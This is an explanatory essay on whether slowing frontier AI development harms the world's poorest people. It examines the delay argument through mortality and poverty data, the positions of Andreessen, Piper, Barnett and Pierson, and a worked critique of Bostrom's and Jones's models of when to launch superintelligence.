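# Does slowing AI harm the world's worst-off?

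## What is the argument that slowing AI harms the worst-off?

Companies in several countries are building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write software, prove theorems and do a growing share of scientific research. Some researchers, officials and company heads want to slow this work because they fear that very capable AI could escape human control or help somebody build a weapon. Others answer with the delay argument, the claim that slowing AI harms the worst-off because the benefits reach them later, or too late. If advanced AI is going to cure diseases and make medicine, food and power cheap, then during every year of waiting, people who could have lived or prospered will die or stay destitute. The investor Marc Andreessen gave a fierce version of the argument in a 2023 manifesto, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom put a version into mathematical form in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*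 (2026).

The worst-off are the people with the lowest incomes, the worst health or the shortest lives. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A slowdown is any measure that delays advances in frontier AI.

### The premises

In full, the argument takes five steps:

1. AI will bring large gains to the poor and the sick.
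2. A slowdown brings those gains later.
3. Some people die or stay destitute in the meantime.
4. The worst-off have the strongest claim to help.
5. The safety that waiting buys is not worth that cost.

The first three premises are factual, and together they show only that somebody loses something from a slowdown, not that it harms the worst-off on balance. An AI catastrophe, meaning an event in which AI kills a large share of humanity or everyone, would kill poor and sick people too, so a slowdown that makes one less likely also protects them. So someone can believe almost all of the argument and still want to go slower. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is an example. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes a father who died a few years before a cure arrived for his disease, but it still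 calls for a slower pace.

Premise 1 is a forecast, as is Amodei's figure of five to ten years. The evidence for the premise is indirect. It consists of what AI has already done in biology and medicine, how much earlier inventions improved health and raised incomes, and what economists' growth models imply. Forecasting whether new cures would benefit the poor also requires knowing who received earlier inventions, and how soon.

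Premise 2 is not self-evident, partly because a wait of a given length need not delay the result by the same length. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect of such a wait using a forecasting model of how AI speeds up AI research. In their forecast, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is this small because researchers keep working with the previous model during the wait, and that model is only slightly worse.

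Delaying an invention may or may not delay its arrival among the world's worst-off. Suppose a vaccine takes fifteen years to get from the laboratory to villages in Niger. If scientists invent it in 2031 instead of 2030, it reaches the villages in 2046 instead of 2045, and people who fall ill in 2045 go without it. But if the arrival date depends on when Niger has enough nurses and refrigerators, the vaccine may arrive in 2045 either way, and the villagers lose nothing. Evidence on premise 2 therefore has to include the history of how technologies spread, as well as models of AI progress.

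Official statistics support premise 3, and they are by far the strongest evidence in the argument. Premise 4 is a moral claim, so no data can settle it, though facts determine whom it applies to.

Premise 5 combines factual and moral questions. It depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how fast waiting lowers that likelihood, and how one weighs the lives on each side. Risk estimates, safety tests and the record of AI incidents bear on the factual questions, but informed people interpret this evidence very differently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) holds that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many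 years of slowdown. If Lifland is right, premise 5 has to be judged separately for slowdowns of different lengths, because a wait of a few months would do little harm and add little safety, while a wait of many years would do far more harm but might achieve most of the possible gain in safety.

### How many people die, and how many are poor

Bostrom's round figure of 170,000 deaths a day is, if anything, slightly low. About 63 million people died in 2025, or about 172,600 a day, according to *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), an article that Our World in Data updates with United Nations figures. *All countries*, from the French demographic institute INED, reproduces a UN projection for 2026 of 7.7 deaths per thousand people in a population of 8.3 billion, or roughly 175,000 a day.

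An estimated 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, the latest year covered by *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026), from UN IGME, the group of UN agencies that compiles these estimates. That is about 13,400 children a day, and roughly one in thirteen deaths among people of all ages. Sub-Saharan Africa accounts for 54 per cent of all deaths before the age of 25, and Southern Asia for another 25 per cent, according to UNICEF's *2025 Child Mortality Report Key facts* (2026).

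The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) counts 811 million people, one in ten, who live on less than $3.00 a day, measured in 2021 prices and adjusted for what money buys in each country. People below this line typically cannot meet basic needs such as food and shelter (Mahler, *Extreme Poverty*, 2026). The United Nations' *No poverty* gives 826 million for the same year and line. Older figures are not comparable because the World Bank raised the line from $2.15 in June 2025. This added 125 million people to the count although the world had not become poorer, according to Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025).

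These numbers set an upper limit on the deaths a delay could lead to. At 172,600 deaths a day, the 126 days that Gould and Bostock's model gives for a 60-day wait would mean about 21.7 million deaths. The delay would lead to that many only if superintelligence were going to abolish death for everyone. The actual toll is that limit multiplied by the share of deaths AI would prevent, and almost all of the factual dispute is about how large that share is and in which countries AI would prevent deaths.

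The harm from slowing AI depends on how quickly poverty and child deaths would fall anyway, as well as on how high they are now. The recent slowdown in progress therefore supports the argument that delay harms the worst-off. Deaths under five have fallen by more than half since 2000, but the pace of decline has slowed by more than 60 per cent since 2015, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026). The share of people in extreme poverty has not changed since 2019. The World Bank estimates that 243 million fewer people would be poor today if the progress of 2000 to 2013 had continued, and it projects that without stronger growth, more people will be poor in 2030 than now.

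The causes of the stall, however, cast some doubt on premise 1. Mahler finds that over half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is rising, often because of conflict and weak governance, and it is far from obvious that new inventions would remove either. According to WHO, proven, low-cost measures and access to good care could prevent most of the child deaths.

### The poor, the gravely ill and the old

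The count of daily deaths and the count of the poor cover different populations, though people who make the argument often cite them together. Europe has less than half of Africa's population, but the rates in INED's table imply about 8.5 million deaths a year in Europe and 11.9 million in Africa. Europe's death rate is higher because 21 per cent of Europeans are 65 or older, compared with under 4 per cent of Africans. The United Nations expects more than half of all deaths worldwide to occur at age 80 or above by the late 2050s, up from 17 per cent in 1995. Many of the 172,600 people who die each day are old, and many of those live in rich countries.

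In the delay argument, "the worst-off" may mean poor people in low-income countries, gravely ill people anywhere, or old people in rich countries. Bostrom groups the old, the sick and the poor together as people who should, other things equal, prefer superintelligence sooner. Each group may well have a reason to, but their reasons may differ, and the same policy may not serve them all.

Suppose a government drops a planned AI slowdown and, as a result, a treatment that slows ageing comes out of AI-led research a year earlier. The treatment costs $30,000 and requires regular visits to a specialist clinic. A woman of 84 in Lyon gets it and gains several good years. It doesn't help a man of 40 in Lyon with a fast-growing brain tumour. It also doesn't help a two-year-old in rural Chad who is dying of dehydration. That child needs a cheap remedy that has existed for decades and a health worker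 within walking distance. If the government instead put the same effort into health workers in Chad, the child would live, but neither patient in Lyon would benefit.

The groups overlap. A farmer in Malawi with cervical cancer is both poor and gravely ill. The ranking also depends on the measure. The woman in Lyon is far from the worst-off by income, but close to the bottom by years left to live. She ranks well by total years of life, having already lived almost twenty years longer than Africa's average life expectancy of 64.4 years.

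### A ban, a paced frontier and rules on products

"Delay" covers several policies too, and they differ enormously in what they would cost.

The delay argument has most force against an open-ended ban, which stops the development of frontier AI with no date for resuming it, because anyone who dies before the ban ends never receives the gains from AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for such a ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), through a treaty of unlimited duration, although Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait.

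A paced frontier is much milder. Companies keep building stronger models but wait between one and the next, as in the proposal for 60 to 90 days. Amodei distinguishes this from stopping or pausing development, which he calls both infeasible and undesirable. Existing models stay in use, so a clinic that relies on one can keep using it but gets a better one later than it otherwise would.

Other rules restrict the use of finished products. A health ministry might forbid hospitals to rely on an AI system that reads X-rays until trials are complete. Patients would have to wait, but frontier AI would advance as before, so this is not a slowdown in the sense defined above. Such rules can delay a useful tool without making a catastrophe less likely. Bostrom warns that calls for a pause may lead to badly designed regulation of this kind, which slows useful applications without reducing the real dangers.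 Delays like these are grounds for criticizing the regulator, but they tell us little about whether companies should wait between models.

Some opponents of a slowdown doubt that the milder policies would stay mild. The pseudonymous forum writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress now depends on investment momentum, that a pause would break it, and that restarting would be hard. On that view, a short pause may amount to a near-ban. Because the argument depends on how investors behave, it applies more strongly to a full stop than to waits during which companies keep training and selling models.

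### The moral terms

Philosophers have several versions of the idea that the worst-off have the strongest claim to help. One is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit of a given size matters more morally the worse off the person who gets it. On this view, a large enough benefit to someone well-off can still outweigh a small one to someone badly off.

Suppose a poor woman scores 16 on a scale of well-being and a rich man scores 81, and the moral value of each life is the square root of its score. Raising her score to 25 adds one unit of value, from 4 to 5, and raising his to 100 also adds one, from 9 to 10. Her gain of 9 points therefore counts as much as his gain of 19, whereas simply adding up well-being would make his gain count about twice as much as hers. Using logarithms instead of square roots gives the worse-off stronger priority, and her gain would then count about twice as much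 as his. The theory itself does not specify how much priority the worse-off should get.

Prioritarian weighting is separate from the point that money does more for the poor. Bostrom illustrates the difference with a hundred-dollar bill. A poor person will usually benefit more from it than a rich one, and on almost any view that is a reason to give it to the poor person. A prioritarian adds that the poor person has the stronger claim even if both would benefit equally, for example because the rich person is out of cash and needs a taxi home. The 9 and the 19 in the example above are already amounts of benefit, so the prioritarian weighting is applied on top of them.

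Sufficientarianism is the view that bringing people up to a threshold of having enough matters most. If the threshold were an income of $3 a day, lifting someone from $2.50 to $3.50 would be urgent, while lifting someone from $80 to $100 would hardly matter. A sufficientarian who also sets a threshold for years of life, say seventy, would consider a treatment for ageing far less urgent than saving a small child's life.

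These views concern how much weight each person gets, and a separate question is who counts at all. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist or who will exist whatever we choose. On this view, the deaths of everyone alive would be a loss to some 8.3 billion people, and we can compare that loss directly with the deaths that a delay would cause among the same people.

On an impersonal view, the welfare of people who may never exist also counts. Human extinction would then also prevent all later generations from existing, so even slightly reducing its likelihood could justify a long wait. Bostrom uses the person-affecting view for his calculations and leaves the impersonal one for later work. Either view is compatible with either kind of concern for the worst-off, so two people can agree entirely about what the poor are owed and still disagree about premise 5 because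 only one of them counts possible future people.

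## Who has made the argument since 2023, and what do they say about the poor?

The public argument began in the spring of 2023 and was first about the sick. After an open letter called for a pause in training the largest AI models, a Twitter user named Josh Cason objected that people with terminal illnesses might not be able to wait until Christmas. The American journalist Kelsey Piper wanted AI to advance a lot more slowly, but she thought the objection deserved full consideration, which she gave it in her essay *The costs of caution*.

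Piper began with the toll of disease and poverty, and put deaths at roughly 150,000 a day. She explained in some detail how AI could help the sick. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, and AI that could do their whole job might supply the equivalent of hundreds of millions. A cure for cancer that might have been expected in 2200 could then arrive within years. Her explanation of how AI would help the poor is much shorter. She said economic progress would bring food, shelter and medicine within reach of people who cannot afford them today. That is plausible, but she doesn't explain how a richer world would make a particular poor household better off. The world economy has grown since 2019, but the share of people in extreme poverty is unchanged.

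Piper still favored slowing AI. Her grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought fast AI progress might be their best chance of living more than a few years longer, but the risk of a catastrophe with no recovery seemed too high to her.

### Andreessen's charge of murder

The best-known version came that October from Marc Andreessen, an investor whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, funds AI companies. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that any deceleration of AI will cost lives, and that deaths AI would have prevented if it had not been stopped from existing are "a form of murder". His examples were deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. Most road deaths do occur in poorer countries, but self-driving cars would mainly help people who buy new cars.

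Elsewhere in the manifesto, Andreessen presents technology and markets in general as the remedy for poverty. He argues that technology creates abundance and that markets lift people out of poverty better than anything else. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, while the other 98 per cent goes to society. In his view, each fall in prices acts like a pay rise for everyone who buys the product. He mentions developing countries when discussing energy, where he wants to raise everyone to the rich world's level of energy consumption and then multiply it by a thousand.

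Andreessen's account of how the poor might gain is serious but incomplete. Nordhaus estimated for the American economy that innovators keep 2 per cent of the value they create, and the rest goes largely to people who can buy or use the product. Andreessen borrows Andy Warhol's remark that the President and a bum on the corner drink the same Coke, and extends it to smartphones and chatbots. The comparison is fair for a chatbot on a cheap phone, but it fails for a cancer drug that requires a specialist's care, because poor patients lack access to specialists.

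The manifesto also lists the "Sustainable Development Goals", the United Nations targets that begin with ending poverty, among its enemies. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* charitably reads the quotation marks around each item as a sign that the idea is fine but governments and companies have taken it too far. Even so, the list would be odd if Andreessen's case rested on the deaths of the poor, and the simplest explanation is that it doesn't. The blurb for the firm's reissued podcast about the manifesto did, though, promise a discussion of how technology can "support marginalized communities" (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2026).

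Fortune (2023) answered the murder charge by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. It also asked about the lives that AI might end. The first question is weak if the AI that discovers drugs is the same general-purpose AI that frightens people, because slowing one would then slow the other, even if nobody intended it. The second is a stronger objection. If blocking a technology that would have saved lives is a form of murder, then releasing one that kills people is at least as bad, so the argument again depends on whether AI is more likely to save lives or end them.

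### Barnett's billion

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, makes a more measured case. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) justifies acceleration by what it would bring billions of people alive now: faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and a wider variety of products. Barnett separately objects to longtermism, the view that the far future should dominate such choices. In an online exchange in 2025, Barnett had said that if a pause set back major medical discoveries by a decade, it could contribute to the early deaths of around a billion people alive today.

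The figure looks too high. At the 2025 rate, about 630 million people would die over ten years from all causes, including some that no medicine could prevent. The total would be closer to a billion if the delay came later in the century, when an older population will have more deaths each year. But correcting the figure does little to refute the argument, because a ten-year delay to an AI that could prevent only a third of deaths would still mean about 210 million preventable deaths.

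Barnett's billion, like Piper's 150,000 a day, is a count of everyone. The total includes the poor, but their poverty doesn't affect the calculation. Barnett consistently makes a claim about people alive today, not about the worst-off by income. Readers, not Barnett, turn it into an argument about poverty. Bostrom is unusual in naming the poor separately.

### Cancer in 2026

By 2026 the standard promise about AI was a cure for cancer. In *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, Demsas (2026) collected examples. Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, listed curing cancer among the wonderful things that can come from AI, and Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said AI could help turn most deadly cancers into manageable conditions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke of curing all disease. Unusually for a statement by a company head, Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving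 Grace* gives poor countries their own section.

OpenAI's Greg Brockman told of a man who had a personalised vaccine made for his dog's cancer. Demsas points out that ChatGPT did not make the vaccine but helped the owner find the right people, machines and techniques. That is useful to someone who has access to such people and machines, but most of the world's poor do not. Even in a rich country, a cure does not reach everyone. Demsas cites American sources reporting that modern drugs cure hepatitis C in 95 per cent of the patients who take them, but that two-thirds of patients do not get proper treatment.

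The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for restraint, said the promise of a cancer cure implies that anyone who slows superintelligence down is in effect letting people die. The group disputes that superintelligence can cure cancer. Piper now has doubts too. She told Demsas that language models are good at tasks where one can check the answer, and that many tasks in cancer research aren't like that. This doesn't contradict her 2023 essay, which was about AI that could do everything a human researcher does, but it makes the early benefits look less certain.

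In June, The Atlantic published *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* by Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored. Pierson has more to gain from fast AI progress than most people because she carries a mutation that gives her a one in four risk of breast cancer by the age of 40. Surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks before she wrote the article. She expects AI to contribute to a cure, but not soon enough to bet her life on it, because the data come from experiments and clinical trials that computers can't speed up. She adds that doctors and scientists have yet to make full use of the AI they already have. According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), she would accept a longer wait for medical gains if it gave society more time to deal with problems such as surveillance, warfare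 and inequality.

A believer in rapid progress has two good replies to Pierson. First, millions of AI researchers could also work on the bottlenecks, looking for ways to test drugs on fewer patients or run factories better. Second, if trials take a fixed time, like the vaccine's journey to Niger, they postpone the benefits of AI, but delaying AI by a year still makes patients wait a full year longer. Pierson's argument therefore depends on her other claim, that fast AI could do harm.

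She can also accept a risk of cancer only for herself. A woman in Kampala who has the same mutation but no access to a surgeon has not agreed to wait, though nobody has asked her about the risks of developing AI quickly either.

Pierson understates how much one episode in the essay matters for poor countries. Days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and the company then shut it down entirely. While such an order is in force, a clinic in Kenya gains nothing directly from faster progress in American frontier AI.

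### The September call and its opponents

In September 2026 several leading AI figures called for AI development to slow down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing forward at all costs seems absurd given the stakes, and that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic to avoid contributing to the race. The call immediately drew objections on different grounds. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported that China called the pacing proposal a "Cold War tactic", a complaint about rivalry between states.

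Ravi Kumar S, who runs the IT services company Cognizant, opposed the proposal in a Time article, *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026). In October the entrepreneur Stephen Messer went further and dismissed the danger itself. In *The death of humanity* (Messer, 2026), he promised "the most magical age in human history" and claimed that everyone who promotes the story of doom has something to sell.

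The lawyer Joel Thayer (2026) proposed in *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* that AI work should shift from self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, to curing cancer. Companies that made this shift would probably advance the frontier more slowly, which is much of what supporters of a slower pace want, so the proposal is less of an alternative to pacing than its title suggests. At the end of November, wolajacy reversed the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to "if no one builds it, everyone dies". This argument includes the poor only because they are mortal, like everyone else.

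People who are arguing about something else give developing countries far more attention. In China Daily's *AI can speed up development of Global South* (2026), two Chinese scholars, Xu Xiujun and Jiang Tianjiao, said that poorer countries can adapt existing AI tools to local needs without building state-of-the-art models. AI could then ease shortages of professionals in fields such as health and education. They said these countries are held back by a lack of electricity, networks, computing power, local data and trained people. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) likewise thought wider adoption was a more immediate concern for India than frontier AI. In *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026), Grigorian urged indebted governments to improve governance and help businesses adopt AI instead of paying for expensive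 industrial policies.

None of this is the delay argument. Faster progress in frontier AI would help these countries somewhat by giving them better tools to adopt, but the obstacles these writers list would remain.

### Coal and "energy poverty"

In 2014 the American coal company Peabody Energy invoked the poor in a similar way when it launched Advanced Energy for Life, a publicity campaign about "energy poverty", meaning the lack of electricity and clean cooking fuel. The problem was real. The International Energy Agency then counted about 1.3 billion people without electricity, and WHO attributed 4.3 million deaths in 2012 to smoke in the home, mostly from cooking over wood, dung or coal. There was also evidence that coal could help, since China had connected nearly all its people to a grid that ran mainly on it.

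Peabody's argument was self-serving when it moved from energy poverty to coal as the solution. The company faced weak demand at home and opposed new American limits on emissions from power stations, but those limits did not stop anyone from building power lines in Uganda. Most people without electricity lived in rural Africa and South Asia, where power lines were a large part of the cost of supplying it. For many of them, a solar panel or a small local grid was cheaper than a connection to a distant coal plant. Coal smoke and a warming climate also harm poor people, and a company worried chiefly about energy poverty would have counted those harms and welcomed whichever source of power reached people first.

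The comparison with AI partly holds. A longer gap between American frontier models does not stop a health ministry in Uganda from hiring nurses or using the models already on sale. But the poor had substitutes for coal, and they may have none for an invention that only frontier AI can make. If one such invention were a lifelong malaria vaccine, a slowdown would delay it.

### Interest and soundness

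Andreessen's firm profits when AI companies grow. Cognizant helps other companies use AI, so its head also has an interest, although Time's *Why Cognizant CEO Ravi Kumar S Wants to Tax AI Use* (2026) shows him backing a tax that the industry is unlikely to welcome. Barnett cofounded an AI startup and reports that a prominent effective altruist publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for it. The claim about a billion deaths can be judged against mortality statistics, which don't depend on that insult or on who employs Barnett.

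Motives are suspect on both sides. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accuses AI firms of using unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thinks that stories of apocalypse and redemption both draw attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Almost everyone in the industry has an interest in the pace of AI, but that doesn't make their arguments wrong. Piper and Pierson argue against their own interest, or their family's, which is good evidence that they are sincere but no evidence that they are right.

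A speaker's stake in the outcome matters when the audience has to take their word. When the head of an AI company forecasts cures within ten years, partly from knowledge of unreleased models, outsiders cannot check the basis for the forecast, so it is reasonable to give it less weight. Readers don't need to discount Bostrom's model in this way, because anyone can change the inputs and recalculate the result.

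### A test of consistency

To judge whether concern for the poor motivates a speaker's argument, it is better to look at what else the speaker supports than at their finances. Anyone who opposes a slowdown because poor people would die during it has granted that those deaths matter a great deal, and so also has reason to support cheaper and quicker ways of preventing them. These include aid, low prices for people who can pay little, and the nurses, clinics and power lines needed to get a remedy to the patient.

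A person may oppose aid because they sincerely believe it fails. Andreessen's list of "patron saints" includes Dambisa Moyo, the Zambian economist who argued in *Dead Aid* that aid has made Africa poorer. Someone who agrees with Moyo can still pass the test by naming and supporting another way to reach people with no money. Failing the test shows only that the speaker has another reason for wanting speed and mentions the poor to make that reason look better. The delay argument could still be sound.

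Andreessen's treatment of the poor is mixed. He wants prices to fall towards zero and energy for everyone, and he accepts that markets can pay for a welfare system that protects the vulnerable. But he writes that "love doesn't scale", and he has no plan for a child whose parents cannot buy anything. Xu and Jiang address the poor well, asking for power supplies, networks, open models, and priority for farming and health. They also have an interest in open models, since Chinese companies publish many of the leading ones, but a village clinic could still use them.

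Advocates of a slowdown should face the same questions. Many of them answer the delay argument by saying that the poor lack nurses and refrigerators, not inventions. If they believe this, they have as much reason as Andreessen to help pay for the nurses.

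## How much AI risk would be worth accepting if only people alive today counted?

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have bypass surgery. The operation could kill the patient that day, but without it the disease will soon kill the patient anyway. The operation represents launching superintelligence, and the disease represents ageing, illness and accidents. Counting only people alive today, Bostrom works out which launch date would give them the most years of life on average.

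### Now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He estimates that without it, the average person alive today would live another 40 years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With superintelligence, he assumes medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 1 in 1,400. At that constant risk, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

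If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching gives each person (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years. This is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%. The general condition for launching is:

x < 1 − (q0 · m1) / (q1 · m0)

Here m0 is the mortality hazard, or chance of dying in a given year, before superintelligence, and m1 is the hazard after a successful launch. Bostrom sets them at 1/40 and 1/1,400. The quality of a year of life is q0 before and q1 after. If the quality is the same, q0 and q1 cancel out and the limit is 97.1%. If life afterwards is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%.

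The limit is so high because the potential gain is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving people 60 more years to live instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33%. If all 60 years were also twice as good, it would be 67%.

A footnote in Bostrom's paper allows x to stand for the share of humanity that the launch kills, as well as for the chance that it kills everyone. One reader pointed out in the online discussion that, with a 97% limit, the formula would then justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable, and that people who care about equality may have reason to judge the two cases differently. That reply is fair, but it also means that the 97% shouldn't be quoted as a tolerable level of risk.

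### When to launch

A patient can also put off surgery until a better surgeon is available. Bostrom's next model assumes that safety research lowers the risk at a steady rate k, so that a starting risk p0 shrinks to p0·e^(−kt) after t years. (His Appendix A calls this rate r.) A person's expected years of life, if the launch comes at time t, are:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−k·t)) / m1

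The first part counts the years people live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best moment to launch, which comes when the risk has fallen to:

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + k)

If the risk is already lower than this, waiting only costs lives, and the best choice is to launch at once.

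Suppose the risk falls by 10% a year. Then k is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and the formula gives 0.0243 / 0.1304, or about 19%. A starting risk of 50% takes 9.4 years to fall to that level, which matches Bostrom's figure.

The best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to 19%, because the loss from waiting one more year then equals the gain. During that year, 2.5% of people die, and each loses an 81% chance of 1,400 more years, which averages to a loss of about 28.5 years per person. The fall in risk is worth about 27.5 years, and the ordinary year of life adds one more. At the start, when the risk is 50%, a year of waiting loses 17.5 years per person and gains about 75, so launching then would be a bad mistake even for someone who cares only about their own lifespan. Waiting the full 9.4 years raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910.

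The table below applies the same formula to other rates of safety progress. The results match Bostrom's, except that he prints 14.3 years where the table has 31.4. A reader found this misprint by rebuilding the model.

| Fall in risk per year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31.4 years |
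| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

In this model, an early launch is best when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. When progress is very fast, the launch soon becomes safe enough that waiting longer isn't worth it. When it is very slow, just as many people die during each year of waiting, but the risk hardly falls. The longest waits are best when progress is moderate or the starting risk is extreme. So someone who thinks safety research is making almost no progress can't use this model to defend a long slowdown, unless they also think launching would mean almost certain death.

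### The model's death rate is too high

Bostrom's constant hazard of 1/40 per year implies that about 21% of the people now alive would die during the 9.4-year wait. The real figure would be far lower. That hazard amounts to 25 deaths per thousand people a year, while the UN projects 7.7 per thousand for 2026. Forty remaining years is a reasonable average, but most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. A constant hazard assigns them the same risk of dying each year at every age, which moves many of their deaths into the next few years.

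This simplification doesn't affect the choice between now and never, which depends only on the total number of years. It matters a great deal for timing, because the harm from waiting another year depends on how many people die in that year. With a hazard of 0.0077 instead of 0.025, the best time to launch is when the risk is about 6%, not 19%, and the wait from a starting risk of 50% grows from 9 years to almost 20. That wait is a little too long, since today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but the corrected figure would still be well over a decade. Bostrom says the models are schematic and advises readers not to fixate on the numbers, but using 0.025 makes delay look more harmful than it is.

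### Impatience, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom then adds three refinements to the model. The effect of each can be illustrated with the 9.4-year wait for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the wait before launch grows to 11.3 years. The gain from a successful launch shrinks because 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years of life today, while the 40 ordinary years are still worth about 18. Bostrom presents discounting as a modest adjustment, and for the timing of a launch in this case it is, but it more than halves the highest risk worth accepting to launch now rather than never, from 97% to about 44%.

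If life after the launch is also twice as good as life before it, the wait shortens to 6.7 years. Further improvements in quality shorten it by less and less. Even if life afterwards were infinitely good, the best wait would still be about three and a half years, because until then safety research would raise the odds of reaching that life by more than death and discounting would lower its value. A large enough gap in quality also reverses the effect of discounting, which then shortens the wait because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

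The third refinement is diminishing returns. Ten extra years matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. To model this, Bostrom raises a person's discounted, quality-adjusted lifespan to the power of 0.74, a typical value from health economics. This lengthens the wait again, to 8.4 years.

This is mild caution. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. A person with the exponent in his main calculation would refuse that bet too, but would take it if heads multiplied their adjusted lifespan by 2.6. Anyone who would still refuse is more cautious than that person.

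### Fast development, then a short pause

In the models so far, a year of safety research is equally useful whenever it happens. Bostrom thinks researchers will learn much more from studying the actual system than from its weaker predecessors. So his more elaborate model separates the time before superintelligence is technically possible from any deliberate pause between that point and full deployment.

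In one scenario, superintelligence becomes possible in five years, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months and 25% a year for the next twelve months. The rate then drops to 5% a year and finally to 2%. The risk falls by 30% in those first 3.6 months, more than in the preceding five years. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5%.

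If the decision-maker can shorten the first period, Bostrom finds that the best choice is to skip the five years entirely, reach superintelligence at once and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

Skipping the five years leaves the risk at launch at about 26%, compared with 20% otherwise. Those six points amount to roughly 490 million expected deaths in a world of 8.3 billion. At the 2025 rate, about 315 million people die in five years from all causes, so skipping the five years would cause more expected deaths than it could prevent. Acceleration still comes out ahead in Bostrom's model because the assumed death rate is about three times the real one, and because discounting penalizes any delay in reaching a better life. The case for pausing late rather than early is much stronger, since it needs only the plausible assumption that people learn more from a real system than from guesses about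 it.

Using safety tests to decide when to launch would be better than fixing a date in advance. In Bostrom's model, riskier systems are more likely to fail the tests, and the decision-maker launches or waits depending on the results. In the scenario above, with the starting risk unknown, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. The benefit depends on whether the people in charge would hold back a system that kept failing.

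### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones approaches the problem through income. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he models a planner who decides how long to use an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction.

Suppose, to use round numbers, that AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year, that it has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and that a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year. Another year of AI is worth the risk until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, when a 1% risk of losing everything cancels out a 10% gain in income. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of income brings the same benefit however rich people already are, the value of life takes 40 years to rise that far. By then incomes have grown 55-fold, and humanity has run a 33% risk of extinction. If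 the benefit of extra income falls faster, with the square of income, the stopping point comes after four and a half years, with incomes up 57% and a total risk of about 4%.

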